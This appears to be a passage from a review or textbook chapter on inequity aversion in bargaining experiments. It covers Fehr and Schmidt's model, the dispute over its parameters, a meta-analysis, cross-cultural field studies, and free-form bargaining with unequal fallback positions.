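| Offer half in the ultimatum game | At least 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first player cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

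(The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half.)

The totals in the first three rows do not differ significantly from the predictions, but the students predicted to make each choice were hardly more likely to make it than the others. In the last row, the total is far from the prediction, yet guilt somewhat predicts individual choices. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the Fehr-Schmidt function can describe average behaviour in several games, one at a time, without describing any person's preferences across them.

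The failure is especially clear for ultimatum offers. Fifteen of the 33 students with a β above 0.5 offered less than half, although both guilt and the actual rejection rates made an equal split their best choice. The totals also agree partly by luck, because the match depends on students with little guilt underestimating the risk of rejection. If they had judged that risk correctly, all of them would have offered half too.

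Random choices can't explain these results, because some decisions were correlated. Students who cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and contributed more to the public good (0.41). Those who demanded more as responders offered more as proposers (0.40). Blanco and colleagues think people tend to expect others to behave as they do, so a demanding responder expects to face demanding responders when he proposes. If so, his high offer is strategic, even though his own sense of fairness shapes his expectations.

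Among these 61 students, α and β were uncorrelated, which does not fit the explanation that high α and high β usually occur in the same person. For 23 of them, β was above α, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Ultimatum data from separate groups could not have revealed this, because offers of half or less depend on the proposer's β and beliefs about responders, while rejections depend on the responder's α. The overall offers and rejections are therefore the same however the two parameters are paired within people.

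The results looked much better for the theory when Blanco and colleagues estimated a single α and β for everyone, together with a logit error. The estimates, 0.91 and 0.38, were highly significant and close to the averages in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. But the error parameter μ was £13.16, very large for games with £20 at stake. With that much error, a person choosing between two options picks the one worth £5 more to him only 59 percent of the time. The error term captures the differences between people that α and β fail to explain.

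Capraro and colleagues found that dictator gifts predicted ultimatum offers to some extent, whereas Blanco and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between their students' β and offers, which was not significant. The two results may be compatible, since a sample of 61 people could easily show a correlation of 0.13 when the true correlation is 0.33. The dictator games also differed, since Capraro's dictators divided a fixed total and Blanco's often had to reduce the total to make payments equal.

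A passage in Camerer's 2003 book, which Blanco and colleagues cite, suggests why people who feel guilt as dictators might not feel it when making ultimatum offers. Camerer suspects that proposers act strategically because they expect responders to "stick up for themselves", and that dictators act more fairly because recipients cannot. On this view, the last player who can affect a person's payoff is responsible for treating that person fairly. An ultimatum responder is responsible for herself, so a proposer may feel little guilt about a low offer even if he would give generously as a dictator.

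The idea fits the weak link between β and offers. It also fits the finding that β predicts the second player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where the second player is responsible for the first. But it does not explain why that choice is so closely related to ultimatum offers, and it does not describe the 42 people in each of Capraro's treatments who gave nothing when they alone were responsible for the recipient.

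### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's parameters

If a person's α and β do not carry over from one game to another, it matters how researchers choose the values. Avner Shaked raised this issue in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), which he emailed to more than 300 game theorists. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) then used inequity aversion as a case study of poor scientific standards in the field.

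One of their criticisms was that ultimatum data do not determine a unique distribution of α and β. Fehr and Schmidt had picked one of many distributions that fit those data and then argued that it also agreed with results from other games. In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt accept that they had many values to choose from, but say that they never claimed to have estimated the distribution and that they had called their comparison with other games rather crude. Blanco and colleagues' results make the problem more serious, because when responders are so demanding that even selfish proposers should offer half, ultimatum offers contain no information about β.

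Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. In three later papers about employment contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors replaced the four types from the 1999 paper with two. They assumed that 60 percent of people had α = β = 0 and the other 40 percent had α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt reply that they used the same two types in all three papers and openly called this a simplification. The contract games had several stages and players who did not know each other's type, and even with two types the analysis filled 10 to 20 appendix pages in each paper.

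They are right that this is not the same as fitting new parameters to every game. But the simplification matters a great deal in the ultimatum game, as applying both distributions to $10 shows.

| | Four types | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average β | 0.315 | 0.24 |
| Best offer for a selfish proposer | $3.33 | Almost nothing or $4.00 |
| Average offer | $4.33 | Between $2.00 and $4.40 |

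In the two-type version, 60 percent of responders accept any offer and the rest reject anything below $4. A selfish proposer is indifferent between offering almost nothing and offering $4, because he expects $6 either way. If 61 percent of people were selfish, he would offer almost nothing, and responders would reject about a quarter of all offers. If 59 percent were selfish, he would offer $4 and nobody would refuse. Fehr and Schmidt did not propose the two-type version for this game, but it shows that a distribution that simplifies one game can make useless predictions in another.

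(Capraro and colleagues mixed the two versions. They list the four types of 1999, but one of the types in their proof has α = 2.)

Binmore and Shaked also disagreed with Fehr and Schmidt about what counts as success. They argued that even the two-type version failed in the contract experiments, because the shares of selfish and fair choices were not 60 and 40 percent. Fehr and Schmidt answered that many people's choices were neither clearly selfish nor clearly fair, and compared average outcomes with the model's predictions instead. In one experiment, employers could pay a voluntary bonus after seeing how hard the employee had worked. The model predicted average effort of 5.4 and an average wage of 15.0, and the actual figures were 5.2 and 15.0. It was much less accurate about the bonus, which averaged 10.4 instead of the predicted 6.2. This error is important because the bonus is the part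 of the contract that depends most directly on the employer's fairness.

Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain such behaviour by social norms triggered by how an experiment is presented. Fehr and Schmidt object that this theory is even more flexible than theirs. Every division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the ultimatum game, so someone who chooses the norm after seeing the result can explain any division. Their objection is fair, but it is not evidence for inequity aversion.

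Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis (2009) also defended the model in *Blaming the Messenger*, where they compared the averages in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution with estimates from four later studies. The estimates ranged from 0.31 to 1.89 for α and from −0.27 to 0.80 for β. Eckel and Gintis concluded that most were statistically indistinguishable from the original averages and that α was always significantly above zero, although in their own table the confidence interval for the lowest α begins at zero. Many of the estimates were also imprecise, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that they match the original averages.

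Eckel and Gintis also acknowledge that nobody had yet compared full distributions, which would have been a better test than comparing averages. Blanco and colleagues did so for their students. Their distribution of α agreed well with Fehr and Schmidt's, but their distribution of β differed significantly. 56 percent of the students had a β of at least 0.5, compared with 40 percent in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution.

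Binmore and Shaked answered both replies in a rejoinder, also called *Experimental Economics*, and said that neither had disputed any of their facts, although Fehr and Schmidt had denied adjusting the parameters to suit each new set of data. Both sides agree that the 1999 distribution was one choice among many and that the later papers used a different one. Researchers avoid much of the criticism if they fix the parameters in advance, as Fischbacher and colleagues did when they added competing players to the ultimatum game.

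### Pooling the estimates

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they found an average α of 0.47, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.64. The average β was 0.33, and the corresponding range was 0.27 to 0.40.

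This β is almost the same as in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, but α is just over half of theirs. A responder with α = 0.47 refuses offers below 24 percent of the sum, while one with Fehr and Schmidt's average of 0.85 refuses offers below 31 percent. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of publication bias, although they saw a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. When they corrected for possible bias, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40.

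Both averages are clearly above zero, so the typical study finds a dislike of inequality. But a modeler should not give everyone these average values. People who all had α = 0.47 and β = 0.33, and knew this about each other, would give nothing as dictators, offer 24 percent as proposers and never reject an offer. All three predictions are wrong. The function can approximate actual behaviour only if the population includes people with high values and people with low ones.

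The pooled estimates also contradict Fehr and Schmidt's account of how envy and guilt are related. In studies that measured both, α was larger than β only about 40 percent of the time, and the two were uncorrelated, as they were among Blanco and colleagues' students. About 40 percent of the estimates of α were zero or negative. A negative α means that people are glad when someone who is already ahead of them gets more.

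Nunnari and Pozzi found higher estimates of α and lower estimates of β in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where one person decides how to divide money. The higher α may partly reflect anger at a greedy partner, and the lower β fits Camerer's idea that people feel less responsible for someone who can defend herself. The two kinds of study had different participants, which could explain part of the difference. But if the difference comes from the tasks, a researcher who measures α and β with simple division tasks and puts them into a bargaining model will predict too few rejections and overestimate how much of a proposer's offer comes from guilt.

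## Evidence from outside student laboratories

Students are younger and better educated than most adults. If either trait affects how people bargain, a hybrid model that fits students may not fit other adults. Researchers have therefore tested such models with foragers, farmers and a sample of the whole Dutch population.

### One parameter for fifteen societies

Barr, Wallace and colleagues (*Homo Æqualis*, 2009) ran three games in 15 societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, wage workers in Accra and farmers in rural Missouri. Only one group consisted of students. Average dictator gifts ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the sum, and average ultimatum offers from 25 to 51 percent. They asked whether differences in inequity aversion alone could explain this variation.

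In their model, a player's utility falls with the variance of everyone's payoffs. If the sum is 1, a player who receives x while the other receives y has a utility of

u = x − (k/4)(x − y)²

where k is the strength of inequity aversion. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so intermediate dictator gifts are possible. Someone with a high k also refuses offers far above half. Barr and colleagues assumed that everybody in a society has the same k and looked for the subgame perfect equilibrium.

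The third game was a third-party punishment game. One player divides the sum with a recipient who has no say, while an observer holds an extra amount equal to half the sum. The observer can pay a tenth of the sum to fine the divider three tenths of it.

| k | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Offers a responder accepts | Gift with an observer | Gifts the observer fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
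| 1 | 0% | 13% | 13% or more | 0% | None |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 19% or more | 17% | Below 17% |
| 4 | 38% | 38% | 25% or more | 31% | Below 30% |
| 8 | 44% | 44% | 30% to 82% | 41% | Below 36% |

Barr and colleagues derived five predictions from the model.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody offers more than half or refuses half, and no actual offer leads to a rejection or a fine | Mostly right about offers and rejections, wrong about fines |
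| Where dictators give more, responders have higher minimums and refuse more of the very high offers | Wrong about minimums, right about very high offers |
| Ultimatum offers rise with dictator gifts and are at least as large | Right |
| Where dictators give more, observers fine more gifts | Weakly supported |
| Gifts with an observer rise with dictator gifts but are smaller | Right |

Between 7 and 10 percent of offers in each game exceeded half. When Barr and colleagues paired every offer with every responder or observer in the same society, 14 percent of pairings led to a rejection and 30 percent to a fine. In the model, neither rejections nor fines should occur when everyone has the same k and knows it.

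The model's most distinctive prediction is that people give less when an observer can fine them. A selfish person should give more in that case, but average gifts fell from 37 percent to 32 percent. The model predicts a fall because the observer already has the average payoff, so her presence makes the group less unequal. Camerer's suggestion that people feel less responsible when someone else can still act would also explain it.

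The match between dictator gifts and ultimatum offers supports inequity aversion but suggests that strategy explains little of what proposers offer. When k is above 1.5, the proposer wants to offer more than the minimum the responder would accept, so the responder's veto does not affect the offer. The lowest average dictator gift in any society was 26 percent, which implies a k of about 2. Under the model, the proposers' own dislike of inequality therefore explains the average ultimatum offer in all 15 societies.

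The strategic motive is clearer in individual choices. People who gave at least 20 percent as dictators offered about the same in the ultimatum game. Those who gave nothing or 10 percent, roughly one person in seven, offered an average of 29 percent in the ultimatum game, 23 percentage points more than they gave as dictators. In the model, such people would offer at most 20 percent, because they expect responders to have the same low k as they do. The actual participants seem to have expected responders to demand more, as Camerer's strategic proposer would.

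### Where local norms matter

A model with a single parameter fails most clearly for responders. The Gusii and Maragoli in Kenya, the Yasawa in Fiji, the Shuar in Ecuador and the villagers of Isanga in Tanzania all gave between 33 and 36 percent as dictators. The model predicts a minimum acceptable offer of 22 to 24 percent for these societies. The actual average was 38 percent among the Gusii, 30 percent among the Maragoli and 6 or 7 percent in the other three. Statistical tests rejected the prediction for only three of the 15 societies, but most had only about 30 responders, so the tests could easily have missed large errors.

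In societies where people set high minimum acceptable offers, they also tended to fine those who gave little to someone else. This suggests that communities have norms about punishment that cannot be seen in dictator gifts. Barr and colleagues propose that most of the societies disapprove of vengeance while the Gusii approve of it. They had independent evidence of such a norm only for the Yasawa, so for the other societies the proposal mostly restates the result.

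Among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, 28 percent of responders refused an equal split. Four of them insisted on the entire sum and said afterwards that they wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbours knew the people who made such demands as difficult and thought they might retaliate with sorcery. Barr and colleagues think they were protecting a reputation as ruthless bargainers. The games were anonymous, but players could tell others afterwards what they had done. A few Hadza, who are known for hard bargaining over meat, also demanded 70 or 90 percent. These people had a strategic incentive from village life that a model of the game alone would omit.

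Maragoli proposers made low offers that responders often refused, and half of all possible pairings ended in rejection. The proposers evidently misjudged what responders would accept. The researcher who ran the sessions reported that they were very long and that some participants were angry by the time they played the ultimatum game. The community had also recently suffered a severe drought and many deaths from AIDS. Any of these could have upset the usual expectations about what others would accept. A model that assumes equilibrium cannot represent such misjudgments.

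### Asking proposers what they expect

A proposer's strategic incentive depends on which offers he expects the responder to refuse, and researchers usually assume that his expectations are correct. *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data* (McElreath, 2004) instead assumes that proposers in small-scale societies estimated rejection rates from bargaining they had seen. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) uses proposers' own answers about which offers they expected to be refused, to measure the strategic part of an offer separately from the preference for fairness.

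The participants belonged to an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Each pair divided €10 in an ultimatum or a dictator game. Proposers chose from eight divisions that did not include an equal split, so a fair-minded proposer had to choose between offering €4.50 and €5.50. After choosing, 377 ultimatum proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer.

Proposers' stated beliefs about acceptance rates were quite inaccurate. The table compares actual acceptance rates with the beliefs that Bellemare and colleagues estimated for young women with little education, a low income and no job. Background made no significant difference to beliefs, so the figures roughly describe other proposers too. The last two columns show what a selfish proposer would expect to earn.

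| Offer | Actual acceptance | Estimated belief | Earnings at actual rates | Earnings at believed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.50 | 15% | 31% | €1.28 | €2.64 |
| €3.00 | 32% | 42% | €2.24 | €2.93 |
| €4.50 | 93% | 54% | €5.12 | €2.99 |
| €5.50 | 91% | 59% | €4.10 | €2.65 |

A selfish proposer who knew the true acceptance rates would strongly prefer offering €4.50 to offering €3.00, but one with the beliefs people actually held would be almost indifferent between them. A researcher who assumes correct beliefs will therefore attribute most offers of €4.50 to strategy and underestimate how much proposers care about fairness.

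This probably explains why the two approaches gave such different forecasts for the dictator game, where beliefs about rejection are irrelevant. Bellemare and colleagues estimated both models from ultimatum data alone, then predicted what a separate group of dictators would give. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that 67 percent of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give €4.50. The model that used stated beliefs predicted 7 percent and 44 percent. The actual figures were 7 percent and 51 percent.

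Stated beliefs also improved the fit for ultimatum proposers under 35. The model with correct beliefs overpredicted the share of these proposers who offered €1.50 by almost 11 percentage points and underpredicted the share who offered €4.50 by 7.5 points. The model with stated beliefs was off by less than 1 point for offers of €1.50 and about 4 points for offers of €4.50. For older proposers, the two models fitted about equally well.

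The proposers' stated beliefs are imperfect data. Proposers earned nothing for accuracy, and someone who had just offered half might have justified it by saying that others would reject a smaller offer. The wording of the question also affected the answers. For an offer of €3, the answers of people asked how many would reject it implied an acceptance rate about 22 percentage points higher than the answers of people asked how many would accept it. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the true belief lay halfway between the two. The successful forecast of behavior in the dictator game is reassuring, because mere justifications would be unlikely to improve predictions for other people in another game.

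### Age, education and very high offers

Bellemare and colleagues used a version of the Fehr-Schmidt function in which envy and guilt can grow nonlinearly with the payoff gap. They found that each further euro of disadvantage bothered people less than the one before, while guilt grew roughly in proportion to the gap. Proposers with more envy also tended to be more pessimistic about their offers being accepted, which fits Blanco and colleagues' idea that people expect others to resemble them.

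Among otherwise similar people, the estimated guilt coefficient was about three times as high for those over 54 as for those under 35. It was about a quarter lower for highly educated people than for those with the least education. Estimates of envy hardly varied with age or education, although they were higher for retired people. Older responders still refused low offers more often. Of those over 54, 79 percent refused €3, compared with 55 percent of those under 35.

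Because guilt varied so much, different groups could make similar offers for different reasons. In simulations based on the estimates, young and highly educated men offered close to half because they expected responders to reject lower offers, while older and less educated men did so mainly because they disliked being ahead. The average guilt of young, highly educated people was close to the average in Fehr and Schmidt's published distribution. If students resemble this group, experiments with students draw on the people among whom strategic proposers are most common.

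Many Dutch responders also rejected offers that would have put them far ahead. About 43 percent rejected both very low and very high offers, and 45 percent refused the whole €10. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is below 1 rules out refusing the whole sum. Among people over 54, 69 percent refused the full amount, compared with 13 percent of those under 35.

These refusals cost responders little on average, however, because they decided in advance about every possible offer and only about 1 percent of proposers offered the full €10. Refusing that offer reduced a responder's expected earnings by around 11 cents. The same applies to the very high offers that Barr and colleagues asked about. Such answers may reflect what people consider proper more than what they would do with the money in front of them.

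### Fairness and error in Zimbabwean villages

Kohler (2006), in *Inequality aversion and stochastic decision-making*, estimated inequity aversion and random error together, using ultimatum games that Abigail Barr had run in Zimbabwe in 1999. The 117 pairs came from 14 villages created by government resettlement in the 1980s and 6 traditional villages. Kohler adapted De Bruyn and Bolton's model and got the best fit when the model's players disliked being ahead as much as being behind by the same amount. Predicted and observed behaviour then overlapped by 64 percent.

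Kohler found that strategic incentives and inequity aversion both mattered among resettled and non-resettled villagers. The resettled villagers were more averse to inequity, and after allowing for this, he found no significant difference in error between the two groups. He also found no difference between men and women.

Kohler (2013), in *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, estimates a utility function separately for resettled and traditional villages. It has the same shape as the one for the 15 societies, and the estimates correspond to a k of about 7.0 in resettled villages and 2.2 in traditional ones. If they made no errors, traditional villagers would offer 27 percent of the sum and refuse offers below 20 percent. With the estimated amount of error, however, their responders would refuse a 30 percent offer 23 percent of the time and a 40 percent offer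 only 10 percent of the time. A proposer with the same preferences who anticipates this does best by offering 40 percent, close to the actual average of 41 percent. Much of the typical offer in traditional villages is therefore a strategic precaution against unpredictable responders.

The estimates for responders rest on very little evidence. Only 38 of the 117 proposers offered less than half, and responders refused just nine offers. In one area the resettled sample consisted of nine pairs, all of whom agreed on 40 or 50 percent. The high inequity aversion that Kohler estimated there therefore comes entirely from accepted offers.

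The model also assumes that proposers know how often responders refuse. Barr had interpreted the same data as consistent with resettled villagers being more cautious towards their neighbours. If the resettled villagers overestimated the risk of refusal, Kohler's method would count their caution as fairness. Stated beliefs like those from the Dutch panel could have distinguished caution from fairness. Even if fairness is the right explanation, resettlement may not have caused it, since fair-minded people may have been more willing to move.

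### Stakes, translation and the researcher's presence

The field experiments used substantial stakes. Barr and colleagues set the sum at about a day's local wage, and the Zimbabwean villagers divided sums worth between half a day's and two days' casual wages. Small stakes therefore don't explain the offers close to half in these villages. The €10 in the Dutch study was far less than a day's pay, which may have made it easier to be generous or to refuse an offer.

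Translation is harder to judge because the same words may remind people of different local customs, even when the wording is accurate. Barr and colleagues wrote neutral scripts in English, and independent translators turned the local versions back into English to check them. Researchers also tested each participant's understanding. Kohler's earlier study found more error in small-scale societies than in industrialized countries, even after he corrected for purchasing power. Misunderstanding could contribute to this, but so could differences between villagers that a single fairness parameter leaves out.

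Participants in the 15 societies made their choices in private meetings with a researcher. Local assistants turned away, but the researcher still learned each decision. Several Shuar said afterwards that they had hoped to make their people look fair-minded. A wish to look generous to the researcher would raise both dictator gifts and ultimatum offers, so it could explain some of the match between them that Barr and colleagues attribute to inequity aversion. The Dutch participants answered online and knew that the researchers would not learn their identities, yet 93 percent of dictators gave something. Widespread giving outside student samples therefore does not require a researcher in the room.

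## Free-form bargaining and unequal fallback positions

In most of the experiments so far, the rules fixed who could make an offer and when. Those rules gave some players an advantage, such as the right to make the only offer in an ultimatum game. In free-form bargaining, both sides can make, withdraw and accept proposals at any time before the deadline. A player's strategic strength then depends mainly on his fallback, the amount he gets if they fail to agree.

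### The Nash bargaining solution

Backward induction needs a fixed order of moves, so theorists use a different solution concept for free-form bargaining. John Nash, after whom Nash equilibrium is also named, proposed in 1950 that players A and B will choose the agreement that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are the players' utilities from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are those from their fallbacks. Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The first three are that no other possible agreement would make one player better off without making the other worse off, that players in identical positions do equally well, and that the units used to measure utility don't affect the outcome. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that removing options the players would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

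Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and without an agreement A gets $6 and B gets nothing. If both are selfish and A's share is x, the product of their gains over their fallbacks is (x − 6)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 8. Each player gets their own fallback plus half of the $4 that agreement adds.

Suppose both players have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 in the Fehr-Schmidt function. If they fail to agree, A ends up $6 ahead, so the fallback gives him a utility of 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 and gives B a utility of 0 − 0.5 × 6 = −3. If A gets at least half, his utility from an agreement is 2.5 + 0.5x and hers is 15 − 2x. The product of their gains over these fallbacks is (0.5x − 2)(18 − 2x), which is largest at x = 6.50. Inequity aversion moves $1.50 from A to B, but A still benefits from his stronger position.

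| A's fallback (B's is $0) | A's share, selfish players | A's share, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $2 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | $8.00 | $6.50 |
| $8 | $9.00 | $8.25 |

When the fallbacks are equal, even selfish players split the money equally. They also do so in cooperative equilibrium when both make demands at once. An equal split is therefore evidence of fairness only if the fallbacks differ.

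In the last row, B accepts $1.75, although with the same α she would refuse anything below $2.50 in an ultimatum game. Rejecting an ultimatum offer removes the inequality, but failing to agree here would leave her $8 behind. Envy therefore gives a player less bargaining power when disagreement would leave the payoffs very unequal.

### Weak reactions to fallbacks

For selfish, risk-neutral players, each extra dollar in a player's fallback should add 50 cents to that player's share and take 50 cents from the other's. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2011) tested this with unequal fallbacks that changed from game to game. Some participants bargained freely, while others made a single demand at the same time as their opponent. Both players always knew the sum being divided and both fallbacks.

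Anbarci and Feltovich found that outcomes changed with both a player's own fallback and the opponent's, but less than predicted, in both games and with both of the sums they used. They prove that standard models of selfish players cannot explain this, even if the players dislike risk, whereas a model with concern for the other player can.

Risk aversion can make fallbacks matter more. Suppose two players are splitting $10, each player's utility is the square root of the money they receive, and A's fallback is $4 while B's is nothing. The Nash solution gives A $7.79, compared with $7.00 if both players are risk-neutral, because B, who would leave with nothing, is more afraid of disagreement.

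In the first three rows of the table, inequity aversion keeps A's share at $5 while his fallback rises to $4. Once his fallback passes about $4.29, his share rises by 88 cents for each extra dollar of fallback, faster than if both players were selfish. The linear Fehr-Schmidt function therefore predicts that people with these parameters will ignore small differences in fallbacks and react strongly to large ones. Experimenters could test this by using a wide range of fallbacks.

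Error could also weaken people's reactions. In *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) name both quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make errors, and concern for others as explanations of such results.

### Fighting after the talks fail

A fallback may also depend on what people do after talks fail, as when a union decides whether to strike. Miettinen and colleagues studied this with 316 students in Jena, who bargained in pairs over 200 units worth 7 euro cents each. If they failed to agree, the stronger player got 200 units and the weaker player got 10, unless she chose to fight. Fighting cost both players the same amount and gave her a chance to win 80 of his 200 units. In half of the groups, if the weaker player fought, both players received the average result of a fight instead of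 a random outcome.

The talks themselves were not free-form. Each player named an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, and the computer randomly chose whose offer counted.

| | Good chance, low cost | Good chance, high cost | Poor chance, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker player's chance of winning | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Cost of fighting to each player | 10 | 58 | 10 |
| Average payoffs after a fight (weaker, stronger) | 56, 134 | 8, 86 | 8, 182 |
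| Chose to fight, random outcome | 89% | 73% | 64% |
| Chose to fight, certain outcome | 83% | 48% | 48% |
| Talks failed | 53% | 37% | 49% |

A selfish weaker player should fight only in the first condition, because fighting in the other two reduces her average payoff from 10 to 8. Many fought anyway. When the cost was high and the outcome certain, about half of the weaker players gave up 2 units to reduce the stronger player's payoff by 114. Anyone whose aversion to being behind (α) is above about 0.02 would do the same.

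The stronger players seem to have expected this. When fighting was expensive, they offered 84 units on average, compared with 77 and 71 in the other conditions, and the talks failed least often. If everyone were selfish, the threat of an expensive fight would not be credible and the talks would always fail, because the stronger player would hold out for all 200 units and the weaker player for at least 10. As in Camerer's account of the ultimatum game, one player's dislike of inequality gives the other a strategic reason to be generous. In their best-fitting model, Miettinen and colleagues assume that players care about inequality only when deciding whether to fight, not while negotiating.

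The linear Fehr-Schmidt function cannot explain why people fought more when the outcome was random, because the average payoffs and gap were the same as when it was certain. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that each additional unit of disadvantage hurts less than the one before, which Bellemare and colleagues had also found in the Dutch panel. Suppose the weaker player's utility is her payoff minus the square root of the gap. When fighting is expensive, accepting defeat is worth −3.8 to her, a fight with a certain outcome −0.8 and a fight with a random outcome about 0. She gambles because a win would nearly close the gap and a loss would leave it no wider than before.

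However, this effect is small because their estimates imply that the pain of being behind is almost proportional to the gap. When the cost is high, the fitted model predicts that 76 percent will fight if the outcome is random and 68 percent if it is certain. The actual figures were 73 and 48 percent. Diminishing envy therefore predicts the right direction but explains less than half of the difference.

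### A third person with no say

In *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021), two people bargained freely over how to divide 72 points among themselves and a third person, who had no say. The bargainers had two minutes and could exchange only numerical offers. If they failed to agree, all three got nothing. The experiment included 96 bargainers in Vienna, each of whom met 15 different partners after five practice rounds.

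Two selfish bargainers would take 36 points each. Because their fallbacks are equal, an equal split between them doesn't reveal their preferences, but what they give the third person can. Schwaninger put three utility functions into the Nash solution and estimated one fairness parameter per person for each function.

| Utility function | Must the bargainers receive equal shares? | Variation in the third person's share explained |
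|---|---|---|
| Compares own payoff with the average, linear | No | 9.7% |
| Compares own payoff with the average, curved as in ERC | No | 68.5% |
| Compares own payoff with each other person's, as in Fehr-Schmidt | Yes | 79.4% |

In the Fehr-Schmidt version, a bargainer who alone pays for a gift to the third person narrows her payoff gap with that person but falls behind the other bargainer. She won't do this if her aversion to being behind (α) is at least as large as her aversion to being ahead (β), so the two bargainers either give equal amounts or give nothing. The bargainers received equal shares in 90.5 percent of agreements. Of the 890 counteroffers that raised the third person's share, only 31 would have cost the proposer more than the other bargainer.

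The model also explains why the same person can be generous with one partner and not with another. Someone with β = 0.45 will agree to give the third person nothing if her partner's β is 0.7, but a third of the points if it is 0.9. In the experiment, the difference between a person's most and least generous agreements averaged 21 points, almost the whole range from nothing to an equal share of 24.

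Greater flexibility does not explain the better fit. When Schwaninger fitted all three functions to random data, the curved one adapted more easily than Fehr and Schmidt's. But he estimated the parameters from the same agreements he used to judge the fit. The estimates correlated only moderately (0.40) with what people gave in a separate dictator game, and he could not predict the bargaining directly from individual choices.

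By contrast, ERC did better in the early three-person ultimatum experiments. Unlike an ultimatum responder, a player in free-form bargaining can answer a selfish proposal with a more generous one and wait for her partner to match it. Many participants waited, and 52 percent of agreements came in the last ten seconds.

### When equality makes the total smaller

The bargainers in Vienna could share equally without losing any money, but Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) made equality costly in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*. They gave 112 students at the University of East Anglia 22 games in which pairs chose from two or three fixed divisions of points, with 20 points worth £1. Each pair could chat and had two minutes to agree. If they failed, both students got nothing. The table shows some of the games with two options.

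| Equal option | Unequal option | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 40 and 120 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 70 each | 40 and 120 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 60 each | 40 and 120 | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50 each | 40 and 120 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 50 each | 40 and 240 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| 50 each | 60 and 240 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Given a choice between equal payoffs and an unequal split of 40 and 120, the Nash solution for selfish players selects the equal option if it gives 70 each, because 70 × 70 is more than 40 × 120, but not if it gives 60 each. Most pairs still chose 60 each, so fairness seems to have mattered. When choosing equality reduced the pair's total payoff by more, most pairs chose the unequal option.

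The last row is the hardest to reconcile with ultimatum data. The disadvantaged player gets only 20 percent of the total. In Fehr and Schmidt's published distribution, 70 percent of people would refuse that share, but 55 of 56 pairs agreed to this division.

Intentions may explain part of the difference. The favoured player could not offer a larger share of the 300 points, and the equal option would have made both players poorer, so choosing 60 and 240 was not greedy. This reasoning is weaker when the options are 50 each or 40 and 240, because the disadvantaged player would earn more from the equal option. Still, 61 percent of pairs chose the unequal option, which gave her 14 percent of the total. She would need an α below 0.2 to prefer that option to no agreement.

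Concern for total gain is one explanation. A player who values the other player's money at just over 5 percent of her own would rather get 40 points while he gets 240 than have 50 each. But a selfish player might also accept 40 because she fears getting nothing. Galeotti and colleagues show that which explanation fits depends on the solution concept. With the Nash solution, selfish players would choose the unequal division, and inequity aversion is needed to explain why some pairs chose equality. With the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which compares how much each player gives up relative to his best outcome, the results of one of the games can be explained only if at least 29 percent of people care about the other player's gain.

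The students' proposals provide more direct evidence. In 14 percent of the games where the options were 50 each or a split of 40 and 240, one player proposed from the start to take the 40. Neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse player has a reason to do this in a single game. Some players may have hoped that such favours would even out over the 22 games, although partners changed and only three games counted for payment.

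A model that combines strategic incentives with inequity aversion fits free-form bargaining over a fixed sum about as well as it fits the ultimatum game. When people can increase the total by accepting inequality, the model must also assume that at least a minority of them care somewhat about the total gain, and that envy is weaker than rejections in the ultimatum game imply.

When a game had two mirror-image unequal options, such as 40 and 120 or 120 and 40, students often played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to choose between them. This let them increase the total without favouring either player in advance. It produced 47 percent of the unequal agreements in such games, and the losers almost always kept their word. In a Fehr-Schmidt function of final payoffs, equal chances add no utility. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.25 would value this gamble at 30 and the option of 50 each at 50.

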